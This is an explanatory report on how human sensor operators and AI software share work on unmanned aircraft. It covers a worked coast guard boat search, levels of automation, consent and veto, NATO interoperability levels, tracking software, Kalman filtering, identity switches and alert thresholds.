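# Human operators and AI in multi-sensor unmanned aircraft

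## What does a sensor operator on an unmanned aircraft do?

An unmanned aircraft flies with nobody on board. People control it by radio from a control station, which can be a handheld console in a field or a room on another continent. The equipment it carries for its mission is called the payload. In this report, the payload is a set of sensors that includes cameras, often a radar, and sometimes a receiver for radio signals. A sensor operator, which some services call a payload operator, points and adjusts these sensors and interprets what they show. Police forces, coast guards, survey companies and armed forces employ sensor operators for both crewed and unmanned aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the job. In this work, AI is mostly software that finds, labels and follows objects in images and radar data. Its share of the job varies by task, and engineers describe it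 in levels of automation.

### The crew

The MQ-9 Reaper, a US military aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres, carries several cameras and a radar and can also carry missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator works the sensors and guides the weapons. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* also lists a mission coordinator, "when required". This person typically passes requests to the crew and findings back to whoever asked for the flight. Analysts work away from the control station, where they examine the video and radar images, live or afterwards, and write reports on them. Unlike the analysts, who can replay the video, the sensor operator has to make decisions while the aircraft keeps moving.

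A team at the forward airfield handles the Reaper's take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States controls it by satellite for the rest of the mission. If the connection drops (known as "lost link"), the Reaper flies by itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control, according to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022).

Crews on remotely piloted aircraft use "manual and computer-assisted" sensors, both active and passive, to acquire, track and monitor objects in the air, at sea and on the ground, according to the official directory of enlisted jobs (Department of the Air Force, 2025). An active sensor, such as a radar, sends out energy and measures the echo, while a passive one, such as a camera, only receives energy. Crews also assist the pilot, monitor the aircraft's flight status and, on armed missions, guide weapons in the last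 part of their flight. MOS Roadmap's *1U071*, an unofficial copy of a fuller entry for the sensor operator's own job, also includes planning before the flight, studying imagery of the area and taking part in the debriefing. The central duty in that entry is judging which targets are valid. The operator "detects, analyzes and discriminates between valid and invalid targets" using radar, daylight, low-light and infrared imagery. The Air Force has since moved Reaper sensor operators into a broader job, and its *Enlisted Multi-Domain Operations Aviator* careers page lists the same duty.

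With a small drone, one person usually does everything. Someone who inspects a roof or searches a wood flies the aircraft, tilts the camera, watches the picture and judges what is in it, often on a single screen. While they look at the picture, nobody is watching the flight path.

### What the sensors show

A day camera records reflected visible light. It shows colour, shape and markings, so it is the sensor that lets an operator read the name on a boat. It shows nothing useful in darkness or through cloud, and sun glare on water can hide a white hull at midday. The operator must also choose between width and detail. If a camera with 1,920 pixels across its picture looks straight down at a stretch of sea 2 kilometres wide, each pixel covers about a metre, and an eight-metre boat is a blur about eight pixels long. If the operator zooms in until the picture spans 200 metres, the boat is 77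 pixels long, but nearly all of that stretch of sea is outside the frame.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit and shows differences in apparent temperature as differences in brightness. People and running engines stand out from cooler surroundings, day and night, but colour and painted lettering mostly disappear. Ordinary window glass and thick fog block the radiation. Water does too, so only the part of a swimmer above the surface is visible. Around dawn and dusk, even an unobstructed object can fade from the image as it passes through the same temperature as its background.

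A synthetic-aperture radar sends out radio pulses as the aircraft flies, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the path as though one very long antenna had received them. This produces a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. Metal edges and corners appear bright. The image does not show colour, heat or lettering, and a fibreglass hull or a rubber raft may reflect very little of the signal.

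Movement also causes errors, because the processing assumes a still scene. An object moving towards or away from the radar at speed *v* appears shifted along the flight direction by about *R* × *v* / *V*, where *R* is its distance and *V* is the aircraft's speed. If the aircraft is flying at 80 metres per second, a boat 20 kilometres away and approaching at 2 metres per second appears 500 metres from its true position. Crews searching at sea therefore usually switch to a sweeping mode that shows echoes as marks on a map.

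A signal receiver picks up what other people transmit. At sea, the most obvious signals come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which larger ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while under way. The operator can get a ship's name this way without seeing the ship. But the receiver shows only vessels that transmit, and many small boats carry no AIS set. A set can also be broken, switched off or transmitting wrong information about its ship. Working with voice communications is a separate profession, which the Department of the Air Force assigns to airborne language analysts. They search parts of the radio spectrum, then record, translate and locate what they find.

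### A search without AI

Suppose an eight-metre fibreglass boat with two people aboard has not returned to harbour by late afternoon. The coast guard sends an unmanned patrol aircraft with a radar, a day and thermal camera in one turret, and an AIS receiver. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it, and a coordinator at the rescue centre talks to them. The mission involves the usual tasks of planning, searching, detecting, classifying, tracking, comparing the sensors, reporting, and pointing the sensors somewhere else. These steps overlap, and the crew may return to earlier ones.

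Planning starts before take-off. The coordinator uses the boat's last known position and an estimate of its drift to draw a box 40 kilometres on each side. The operator enters the box into the system, agrees with the pilot on the height and spacing of the flight lines, and chooses which sensor to use first. That choice depends on what each sensor could show of this boat. Fibreglass gives a weak radar echo, and in two hours it will be too dark for the day camera.

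The operator still begins the search with the radar, because the camera cannot cover the whole box. At a picture width of 2 kilometres, each frame covers a little over 2 square kilometres, so the operator would have to inspect about 700 frames for an eight-pixel smear to search all 1,600 square kilometres. Instead, the operator sets the radar's range and its gain, the amplification of the echoes, and moves the camera over the nearer water while the radar sweeps. Too much gain makes every wave show up brightly, while too little may hide the boat along with the waves. No table gives the right setting for this sea and this hull, so the operator finds it by adjusting the control and watching the wave echoes thin out.

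After forty minutes, the screen shows a dozen marks that stay in place from sweep to sweep, unlike wave echoes, which come and go. Deciding that such a mark is an object rather than the sea is called detection. The operator does this by eye and memory, and flags each object's position on the map.

Camera time is scarce, so the operator first compares the radar marks with the AIS broadcasts. Seven of the twelve marks lie close to a ship's reported position. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres in a minute, so if its last message is a minute old, the operator has to estimate its current position before deciding whether the mark and the broadcast belong together. Where two ships pass near each other, the operator can easily match a mark to the wrong ship. The other five marks have no matching broadcast. Any of them could be the missing boat, but the radar may also not have detected the boat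 yet.

The operator turns the camera to the first of the five objects, zooms in and focuses. It is a buoy. The second is a drifting tree trunk, and the third is a pale hull seen end-on. Deciding what kind of thing a detected object is is called classification, and the operator does it by comparing the object's length, shape and movement with the description from the harbour. It is getting dark, so the operator switches to the thermal camera. The hull has cooled to the temperature of the water and barely shows, but two warm shapes stand out above it. The engine is dark, which fits a boat that broke down at midday, since an engine that had run within the past hour would be bright.

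The boat drifts and the aircraft cannot stop, so the pilot circles while the operator uses a hand controller to keep the boat in the picture. Every few minutes, the operator notes the boat's position and works out which way it is drifting. These notes make up a track, a running estimate of where the object is and how it moves. Sometimes a swell hides the boat, and the operator has to predict where it will reappear, then judge whether the shape that appears there is the same boat.

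The operator reports the position, time, drift and description to the coordinator, and says how sure they are of the find. For example, the operator might report a pale boat of about eight metres, with two people aboard, a cold engine and a name that is not legible. If the operator doesn't mention that the name is not legible, the rescue centre may mistake a probable find for a certain one and call off the rest of the search.

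Two marks remain unchecked, and nobody can look at them while the camera stays on this boat. Keeping it there lets the crew give the lifeboat a new position every few minutes, and if they looked away they might lose the boat in the dark. But if this is the wrong boat, the right one is still out there. The crew keeps the camera on the boat while the radar continues to sweep.

### Workload, awareness and two kinds of error

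Few of the tasks in that search are hard on their own, but the work becomes hard when the coordinator asks for a position, the boat slips behind a swell and a new mark appears on the radar, all within ten seconds. Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and time. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask people to rate a task they have just done, and the best known of these is NASA-TLX. They also measure it indirectly through physical signs. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022) lists changes in pupil size, gaze, blinking, heart rhythm and skin conductance among them.

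*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports an experiment in which workload was higher when several events happened at once. Participants from an online task marketplace monitored several drones and rated their workload on a form of NASA-TLX. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in two scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two others where events coincided. When events coincided but participants could keep their eyes on the map, without turning to a separate video window, the median was 74. The participants were not trained operators, so their ratings are weak evidence about a professional crew. The sensor operator in the boat search would also have the extra work of switching between displays, with a radar map, a camera picture and a list of broadcasts to watch.

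Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. For the operator watching the boat, this means knowing that the hull is drifting with a cold engine, that it is probably the missing one, and that in an hour it may be in a shipping lane. High workload can reduce this awareness. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* cites a study by Coyne and Sibley in which operators tracked targets and other vehicles on a map. Their situation awareness fell when the task load was high, and the drop was associated with less time spent looking at the map.

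A false alarm is an alert when no object is there, and a miss is a real object that raises no alert. An operator who flags a wave crest as an object has raised a false alarm. The buoy was neither, because the radar correctly marked a real object and the camera then showed that it was the wrong object.

Turning up the gain makes the operator less likely to miss the boat but adds false alarms. If thirty wave echoes join the list, checking each with the camera for two minutes takes an hour of the search. Turning the gain down shortens the list but may leave the boat off it. The crew discovers false alarms by checking them, but after a miss the operator may mark that stretch of sea as empty, with nothing in the log to show the mistake.

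### Why AI came into the work

The patrol aircraft has one sensor operator. In a ten-hour flight, its two cameras can record twenty hours of video, in addition to the radar sweeps and AIS messages. The Reaper's turret alone has both infrared and daylight cameras, and the crew can view the video from each as a separate stream during missions that run around the clock.

Demand for flights also grew faster than the number of crews. The 33rd Fighter Wing reported around 2009, when the first class of ten enlisted sensor operators began training, that the US Air Force was flying 660 percent more unmanned aircraft missions than five years earlier. In 2019 the Air Force still had only 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised posts, a shortfall of 28 percent, up from 10 percent in 2016, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). The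 figures come from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, whose *Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that the service was also missing its staffing targets for pilots.

Those numbers are some years old, and they count empty posts, which are only an indirect sign of how much video went unwatched. Even if every post were filled, each extra camera on a flight would add an hour of video for every hour in the air without adding anyone to watch it. Operators turned to AI because their aircraft were collecting more video than people could watch.

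## How is control divided between operator and AI?

When software takes over part of the boat search, somebody has to decide what it may do without the operator's approval. That decision sets the level of automation, which is how much of one task the machine does and which part the person keeps. Many sources call this the "level of autonomy" instead.

### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, including their mechanical arms and sensors. Its table of levels is three pages long, and most later authors shorten it. The list below follows the short version in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) and applies the levels to one decision from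 the boat search: which of the five unexplained radar marks the camera should look at next.

1. The operator picks the mark and turns the camera without help.
2. The computer lists the marks that the camera could look at.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one mark.
5. The computer turns the camera to that mark if the operator approves.
6. The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto the move, then turns the camera.
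7. The computer turns the camera, then tells the operator.
8. The computer turns the camera and tells the operator only on request.
9. The computer turns the camera and tells the operator only if its program rates the move as worth reporting.
10. The computer turns the camera and ignores the operator.

The levels are ranked, but the steps between them involve different kinds of change. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. From level 7 to level 9, the camera moves in the same way, but the operator hears less about it. Calling level 8 twice as automated as level 4 would therefore make no sense.

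### Why one number for an aircraft misleads

The scale describes a choice and its execution, but not how the five marks got onto the screen. An error in producing them can ruin the search before anyone chooses anything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a separate level of automation to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. On the patrol aircraft, the radar might sweep by itself and software might propose which echoes are objects. The operator might then pick the next mark unaided, and the turret would swing to it and focus automatically. That aircraft would have a high level of automation for acquiring and acting, a middling one for analysing, and the lowest for choosing.

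A designer who uses the model tries out a level of automation for each function and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, alertness to errors and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the software is and the consequences of a wrong action. A wrong camera move wastes a couple of minutes, but a wrong report to the rescue centre may end the search, which is a reason to automate pointing further than reporting.

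Averaging the four levels would lose this information. Suppose aircraft A has level 9 for acquiring and analysing and level 1 for choosing and acting, while aircraft B has the reverse. Both average 5. On aircraft A, software runs the radar and labels the marks, and the operator decides where to look and steers the camera by hand. On aircraft B, the operator adjusts the gain and finds the marks by eye, and software then decides where to point the camera. An operator trained on one aircraft would have to learn a different job on the other.

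Another problem with scales that rate a whole vehicle is that they often measure something other than the division of work. Atyabi and colleagues describe a chart by Clough that runs from 0, for a radio-controlled drone, to 9. An aircraft reaches levels 3 to 5 by coping with faults and unexpected events, and levels 6 to 9 by cooperating with other aircraft. An aircraft built to work alone therefore cannot rate above level 5, even if software does everything the sensor operator used to do.

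Atyabi and colleagues also scored three imaginary underwater vehicles on Clough's chart and two other scales. The first vehicle planned its route and rearranged its tasks when it fell behind schedule. The second planned its route but left the rearranging to an operator, and a person steered the third throughout. Atyabi and colleagues concluded that none of the scales adequately showed these differences. A scale from Draper, a US engineering laboratory, gave all three vehicles the same result because it counts what a vehicle can do regardless of whether a person or a computer supplies the ability. The same flaw would affect scores for real vehicles.

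*Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a report from a US air power institute, rates flying, mission tasks and teamwork with other aircraft separately, with five levels in each category, instead of using a single number. The Reaper's ability to fly to a set area after a lost link would count towards its flying rating but not its mission rating. But the mission category covers both managing sensors and releasing weapons, so a designer would still need to rate those tasks separately.

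### NATO's levels measure access

NATO's STANAG 4586 standard lets one country's control station work with another country's unmanned aircraft. It contains five "levels of interoperability". Each level sets what a person or control station may receive or control. Readers can easily mistake these for levels of automation. In the boat search, the levels might work out as follows.

| Level | What the holder may do | Who might hold it |
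|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | The rescue centre, watching video that the control station passes on |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | The lifeboat crew, with their own receiver |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | The sensor operator, or a coast guard ship that takes over the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The pilot |
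| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The team at the airfield |

These levels do not depend on how much of the work is automated. The coast guard ship holds level 3 whether its crew steer the camera by hand, approve moves that software proposes, or supervise software that steers it. The airfield team holds level 5 whether it lands the aircraft with a joystick or with the single command that NATO requires of an "automated" landing. The lifeboat crew would still be at level 2 if AI took over all the sensor pointing.

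The levels have also changed meaning over time. In an older FAS slide, *Interoperability Levels*, each level from 3 upwards includes the one below, so anyone who could fly the aircraft could also control its sensors. A draft of the standard's third edition makes the levels independent, so a pilot can hold level 4 without any control of the camera. NATO issued a newer edition in April 2017, but NATO's guide to implementing the standard describes level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery. Readers of a contract that says only "level 5" may need to check which version it refers to.

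### Consent and veto

Levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale matter most for sensor work. At level 5, called consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves. At level 6, called veto, the machine carries out the action unless a person stops or corrects it, so the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

Suppose the software classifies three radar marks as wave echoes and proposes to delete them all at once. The operator needs six seconds to check each mark. Under a veto with a ten-second limit, the operator can finish checking only one mark before time runs out. The other two disappear without a complete check, and one of them may be the boat. Under consent, all three marks stay on the map until the operator has checked them, which takes 18 seconds.

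A camera that needs the operator's consent for each move stays where it is while the operator spends five minutes on the radio with the coordinator. With a veto instead, the camera would move unless the operator objected, and could examine two more marks in that time, at two minutes each. A veto therefore suits actions that the operator can easily undo, such as turning a camera towards a buoy. It is much less suitable for deletions and outgoing reports, because somebody may act on a mistake before the operator notices it.

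A veto also works only if the operator learns of the action, has time to judge it, and can send a command to stop it. None of this is possible when the link is lost. A machine that needs consent then stops at its next proposal, but one that works under veto carries out its whole plan, so designers have to write a separate rule for lost links.

Consent can also give the operator little control if it covers too much. An operator might approve the instruction "look at every mark that has no AIS broadcast" at the start of the flight. The software then moves the camera dozens of times without needing approval for each move. A description of the system should therefore state what each approval covers.

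### In, on and out of the loop

Military and engineering writers often describe this division by the person's place in a "loop", a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person "in the loop" usually has to act before the cycle can finish, as under consent. A person "on the loop" watches the machine complete the cycle and can step in, as under veto. When the person is "out of the loop", the machine completes the cycle and nobody can step in.

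Phrases such as "man-in-the-loop" cause confusion because an aircraft has many control loops. NATO's glossary describes waypoint control, in which a person sets points on a map and the aircraft flies between them, as "semi-autonomous or man-in-the-loop". The person is in the loop that chooses the route, but the aircraft adjusts its wings and engine many times a second without the person's involvement.

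"On the loop" also covers very different amounts of control. One operator may have ten minutes to stop an action, while another has two seconds. Some people would use the phrase even for level 7, where the operator learns about the action afterwards. Learning afterwards may be enough for a camera move, which the operator can reverse, but if the action was sending a wrong report to a rescue centre, the centre may already have called off its boats.

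Researchers who study human performance use "out of the loop" in another sense, for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses the term this way and treats intermediate levels of automation as a remedy. An operator who can still veto the machine's actions but has not looked at the radar for ten minutes is out of the loop in this sense, even though their authority places them on the loop. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing number of jobs in which automation leaves operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

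### The boat search, task by task

The table shows what the operator does in each part of the boat search under manual control, consent and veto.

| Task | Manual | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Agrees the flight lines with the pilot and sets the radar's range and gain | Approves or changes the search plan that the software proposes | Watches the software carry out its plan and changes it if it leaves a gap |
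| Detect | Looks for marks that stay in place from sweep to sweep and flags them | Accepts or rejects each proposed mark before it goes on the map | Deletes false marks that the software has put on the map |
| Classify | Compares the object's length, shape and movement with the description of the boat | Confirms or rejects a label such as "buoy" before the system stores it | Corrects wrong labels, which otherwise stand |
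| Track | Keeps the boat in the picture with the hand controller and notes its position | Approves the start of a track, and approves each match when the boat reappears from behind a swell | Watches the automatic track and takes over if it jumps to another object |
| Fuse | Estimates where each ship has moved since its last AIS message and matches it to a radar mark | Approves each match between a ship and a mark | Separates ships and marks that the software has wrongly matched |
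| Point | Steers, zooms and focuses the camera | Approves each camera move | Stops a camera move or sends the camera somewhere else |
| Report | Writes and sends the report | Checks and approves the software's draft before it goes out | Stops or corrects the draft before the time limit; after that, can only send a correction |

A crew can choose a different arrangement for each task and change it in mid-flight. With seven tasks and three arrangements for each, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible combinations at any moment. One reasonable choice would be to let the software point the camera under veto while it checks the unexplained marks, and to require consent once the camera has found a likely boat, since looking away could lose the boat in the dark. Reports would need consent throughout.

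The rows also affect each other. If the detection software treats the weak echo from the fibreglass hull as a wave and never proposes it as a mark, the operator could approve every label, match and camera move, and the boat would still be missing from the map. Consent and veto apply only to what the software proposes. To find an object it missed, the operator has to look at the unprocessed radar picture, which is part of the manual job that the software was supposed to take over.

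### The dispute over levels

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus designers' attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operators work together. The task force wanted designers to ask which person or machine should make each decision, how that changes over a mission, and what trade-offs each choice creates elsewhere in the system.

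The roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues object to dividing the work at all. They think much of it is joint, and that the design should start from what each party needs from the other. For each task, they ask who could do it alone, who could help, and what both must be able to observe, predict and direct for that help to work.

When a swell hides the boat, the operator needs to see that the tracking software has lost sight of the boat and is estimating its position. The operator also needs to predict where the camera will look next and to redirect the software if it picks the wrong shape. The software needs the operator's description of the boat, a signal before the operator moves the camera, and a way to alert the operator.

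Two trackers at the same level on the ten-level scale can differ on all of these points. For example, one might keep a solid box on the screen even when the box's position is a guess, while the other might switch to a dashed outline that grows as its estimate becomes less certain. The operator can veto either tracker, but only the dashed outline shows when to do so.

Another objection is that level models built on theories of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match real life. David Kaber, who helped develop such models, raised this possibility, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept it in their response to him. All three want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

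Defenders of levels of automation can answer that someone must still choose between them. However well the tracker and the operator inform each other, a programmer has to decide what the software does when the operator gives no input. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* explains that intermediate levels also grew out of dissatisfaction with all-or-nothing automation, and researchers have since compared them in experiments. The defenders considered teamwork too. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation changes people's work and can create new demands for coordination.

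The critics have the stronger argument against giving a single rating to an aircraft, or even to a whole mission. A level is still useful for a single task, because it specifies something that designers using the interdependence approach must also decide. For the boat tracker, they would need to specify whether it waits for the operator's consent or acts unless the operator vetoes it. They would also need to specify what it shows the operator, how far ahead, and which commands it accepts.

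### HADRON: matching automation to skill

*HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian military research project and shows how designers might divide the work differently for different users. The armed forces cannot give every soldier long training as a drone pilot, so the project plans "three levels of autonomy", although these are three kinds of help. Novices get simple controls, experts get a station for supervising several drones, and both get software that helps interpret the sensor data.

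A novice might be a soldier on foot who must watch the surroundings as well as the drone. The soldier would use voice commands to send it to a point or start a pre-programmed mission, and the drone would report back in speech. The team also plans control by tablet, motion-sensing gloves and augmented reality, which overlays information on the user's view. An expert would send several drones on patrol and intervene only at critical moments or when something goes wrong.

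The expert's role is close to a veto because approving every action would take too long. If six drones each proposed one camera move a minute and the expert needed 15 seconds to judge each, approvals would take 90 seconds for every minute of flight. The choice is harder for a novice, who needs the most help but is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. A soldier who is watching for danger may also miss a ten-second limit.

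The planned software would detect, locate and track people and vehicles and label them friendly, unknown or enemy. Casado Fauli and colleagues want the human to remain "an important actor in the loop", but they do not say whether an operator must confirm the label "enemy" before the system uses it. Their paper is a project plan without test results, so it offers no evidence yet that adapting the automation to the operator's skill reduces errors.

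## Who does what in detecting and tracking a target?

In the boat search, the sensor operator found marks by eye, kept the hull in the picture with a hand controller and predicted where it would reappear after each swell. Tracking software does the same things many times a second. A "target" in this work is any object the crew wants to follow, such as a missing boat or a military vehicle.

### The tracking cycle

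Most trackers repeat one cycle for every video frame or radar sweep. The software detects objects, predicts where the objects it already follows should be, matches the new detections to those predictions and updates each track. If a track gets no match, the software continues it on prediction alone for a while and then drops it. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker for vehicles in drone video that works this way. It borrows most of its steps from earlier trackers, so its settings give a fair idea of how such programs work.

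Detection is usually the job of a neural network, a program trained on a large set of labelled pictures. It draws a box around each possible object and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores rank the boxes, but a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60 percent chance of being right. The tracker that Chou and colleagues built discards boxes that score below 0.3 and starts new tracks only from boxes that score at least 0.6. Boxes in between can only continue an existing track. The tracker confirms a new track after three matches in a row. If glare on the water produced a false box in one frame out of a hundred at random, three in a row would occur about once in a million tries, but glare that stayed in the same place for a second would still pass this test.

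Under these rules, the fibreglass boat might never get a track. After dark, its hull might score 0.25 and drop off the list, or score 0.4, which is too low to start a track. An operator who spots the two warm shapes can draw a box by hand, if the system allows it, and let the software follow the boat.

The operator also chooses which object to follow closely. Software can track dozens of objects at once, but the patrol aircraft's turret can point at only one place at a time. Even if the network correctly labels an object "boat", the operator has to judge whether it is the missing boat by using the harbour's description, which was not part of the network's training.

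The simplest way to predict the boat's next position is to assume steady movement. If the boat drifted one metre east in the last second, the software predicts that it will drift another metre east in the next. In video, the software can predict the box's width and height in the same way, because the box grows as the camera gets closer.

To match predictions with new detections, the tracker compares each possible pair on how close the detection is to the predicted position, how much the two boxes overlap, and how similar the objects look. Chou and colleagues give these measures weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The tracker combines them into a mismatch score for each pair and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score.

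For example, suppose ship A has a mismatch score of 2 with mark 1 and 3 with mark 2, while ship B has scores of 3 and 9. Giving ship A its best match, mark 1, leaves ship B with mark 2, for a total of 11. The software instead pairs ship A with mark 2 and ship B with mark 1, because that total is only 6. A hurried operator who matches one ship at a time could easily choose the first pairing.

### The Kalman update

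After a match, the software has both a predicted position for the object and a new measurement of it. Most trackers combine the two with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

Take the boat's distance from a reference point along a single line. The software predicts 100 metres, with a variance of 100. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the prediction is typically off by about 10 metres. The sensor then measures 112 metres with a variance of 25, a typical error of 5 metres. The filter first calculates the gain, which is the share of the difference that it will accept:

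gain = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

new position = 100 + 0.8 × (112 − 100) = 109.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20

The estimate moves most of the way towards the measurement, because the measurement is more precise. The new typical error is about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. In a rough sea, the measurement variance might be 400 instead. The gain would then be 0.2, and the estimate would move only to 102.4 metres. Engineers have to choose or estimate these variances, and if they get them wrong, the box on the operator's screen may lag behind the boat or jump about with every wave.

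These three lines don't check whether the measurement came from the boat. If the object at 112 metres were a drifting tree trunk, the filter would still give 109.6 metres and a variance of 20. The small variance describes the uncertainty in the boat's position only if the measurement came from the boat, so an operator who sees a tight, steady box still has to check what is inside it.

### When a swell hides the boat

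While a swell hides the boat, the sensor provides no measurements, so the software can only predict the boat's position. The uncertainty of that prediction grows over time, and it grows faster for objects that move less predictably. In the table, the variance starts at 20 and rises by 16 for every second without a measurement. The last column shows how far a new detection can be from the prediction and still be accepted, if the designer wants that range to include the real boat 95 percent of the time. Chou and colleagues use the same percentage.

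| Time hidden | Variance | Typical error | Gain at the next measurement | Accepted distance either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 4.5 m | 0.44 | 13 m |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 10 m | 0.80 | 22 m |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 22 m | 0.95 | 45 m |
| 60 seconds | 980 | 31 m | 0.98 | 62 m |

A tree trunk 50 metres from the predicted position is too far away for the software to match after 30 seconds, but close enough after a minute. By then the gain is so high that one wrong match would move the track 49 metres towards the trunk. In a two-dimensional search on a map, the area in which the software accepts matches would be about eight times as large after a minute as after five seconds.

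Real uncertainty can grow faster than this. If the software's estimate of the boat's speed is wrong by half a metre per second, that error alone will put the prediction off by 30 metres after a minute.

Tracking software eventually has to stop looking for a target it can no longer detect. Chou and colleagues' tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames, or one second of video at 30 frames a second. In one of their test videos, a vehicle was hidden for 50 frames, and the tracker gave it a new number when it reappeared. A long swell can hide a small boat for several seconds, so a tracker with this limit would keep losing it. The designer could raise the limit, but the software would then search a wider area containing more objects it could mistake for the boat.

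The operator can help by keeping the camera pointed at where the boat should reappear. If the software gives the boat a new number when it comes back into view, the operator links the new track to the old one to keep the record of its drift continuous.

### How a track ends up on the wrong object

Researchers count an identity switch each time the tracker changes the number on a real object. When the object gets a new number, as the vehicle did after 50 frames, its history is broken up, but the operator can see the new number and repair the record. A switch is more serious when the old number moves to another object, because the track then looks unbroken. Chou and colleagues consider a wrong match between similar neighbouring vehicles worse than a missed match, and they set up their matching accordingly.

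Many failures begin with occlusion, when something hides the object. If a lamp post covers even half of a car, the software's stored picture of the car will include some of the lamp post and may not match the car when it comes out on the other side. For this reason, Chou and colleagues' tracker does not store the appearance of low-confidence detections.

Tracking can also fail when objects look alike, especially if they are small. When Chou and colleagues matched vehicles by appearance alone, they counted 224 identity switches, compared with 172 when they also used position and overlap. In a wide picture, the missing boat would look like almost any other small boat. If the operator zooms in to tell them apart and the prediction is wrong, the boat can drift out of the narrower picture.

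The choice of tracker also makes a large difference. Chou and colleagues tested six trackers on the same 20 videos, using detections from the same detector, and the number of identity switches ranged from 139 to 941. Their own tracker had 172, more than two of its rivals had, although its overall accuracy was slightly better. They had chosen its weights using the test videos, which may have helped it a little. They also compared the six trackers on two videos that each showed three vehicles driving under a bridge. One tracker, OC-SORT, kept all three vehicles' identity numbers in one video and changed all three in the other. Six vehicles are too few to rank the trackers, but a crew could not safely assume that a tracker that had worked at one bridge would work at the next.

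*Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test because most of the 11 trackers it compares came from other research groups. Ye and colleagues flew a small consumer drone at 80 to 120 metres and made it turn, climb and zoom sharply. Identity switches in the test videos ranged from 256 to 6,452. Overall accuracy was 11 to 25 percentage points lower for all 11 trackers than on MOT17, an older and widely used set of videos. Ye and colleagues traced the identity failures mainly to long occlusions and sharp changes in viewpoint. The patrol aircraft would cause such changes in viewpoint just by circling the boat, which looks long from the side and short from the end.

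Camera movement also causes tracking errors, because a still object appears to move when the camera turns. Software can estimate how far the whole picture has shifted between frames and subtract that shift. This correction reduced the best tracker's identity switches from 439 to 256. It may work less well over open sea, where the background is moving too.

That tracker, TrackTrack, scored 74.8 out of 100 for keeping identities consistent. It made only 256 identity switches but missed objects 71,034 times, counting each object once per frame. That is about 27 percent of the times an object was present. Prediction can fill a short gap in detection, but after a switch to the wrong object, every later position goes into the wrong record until somebody corrects it.

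Software may also fail because a place looks different from its training pictures. Project Maven, a US military programme that applied AI to drone video, had this problem when it sent its first software to the Middle East in 2017. Its leader, General Jack Shanahan, explained that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, IBTimes UK reported. His team therefore considered the first five days of a deployment essential for refining the software, and analysts corrected its labels. A network trained to recognise boats from pictures of sunny marinas could have similar trouble with a cold hull at dusk.

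The operator can often recognise a jump because the object seems to behave implausibly. For instance, a drifting boat may seem to speed up suddenly, or two people may seem to vanish while their boat stays afloat. In the earlier example, a false move of 49 metres over a minute would look like a drift of about 1.6 knots. If the operator accepts this false drift, as people sometimes accept wrong labels, the rescue centre may send the lifeboat in the wrong direction. An operator who notices the jump selects the right object again and removes the false positions from the track.

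### Where to set the alert threshold

Before any of this can happen, the software has to alert the operator to the object. It does so when the confidence score passes a threshold, which someone has to set. Suppose the software examines 2,000 candidate objects an hour, of which two are small boats and the rest are wave crests, birds and floating rubbish. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
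|---|---|---|
| Boats that raise an alert | 95% | 80% |
| Other objects that raise an alert | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real alerts an hour | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| False alarms an hour | 20 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9 of 22, or 9% | 1.6 of 3.6, or 44% |
| Boats missed in ten hours | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

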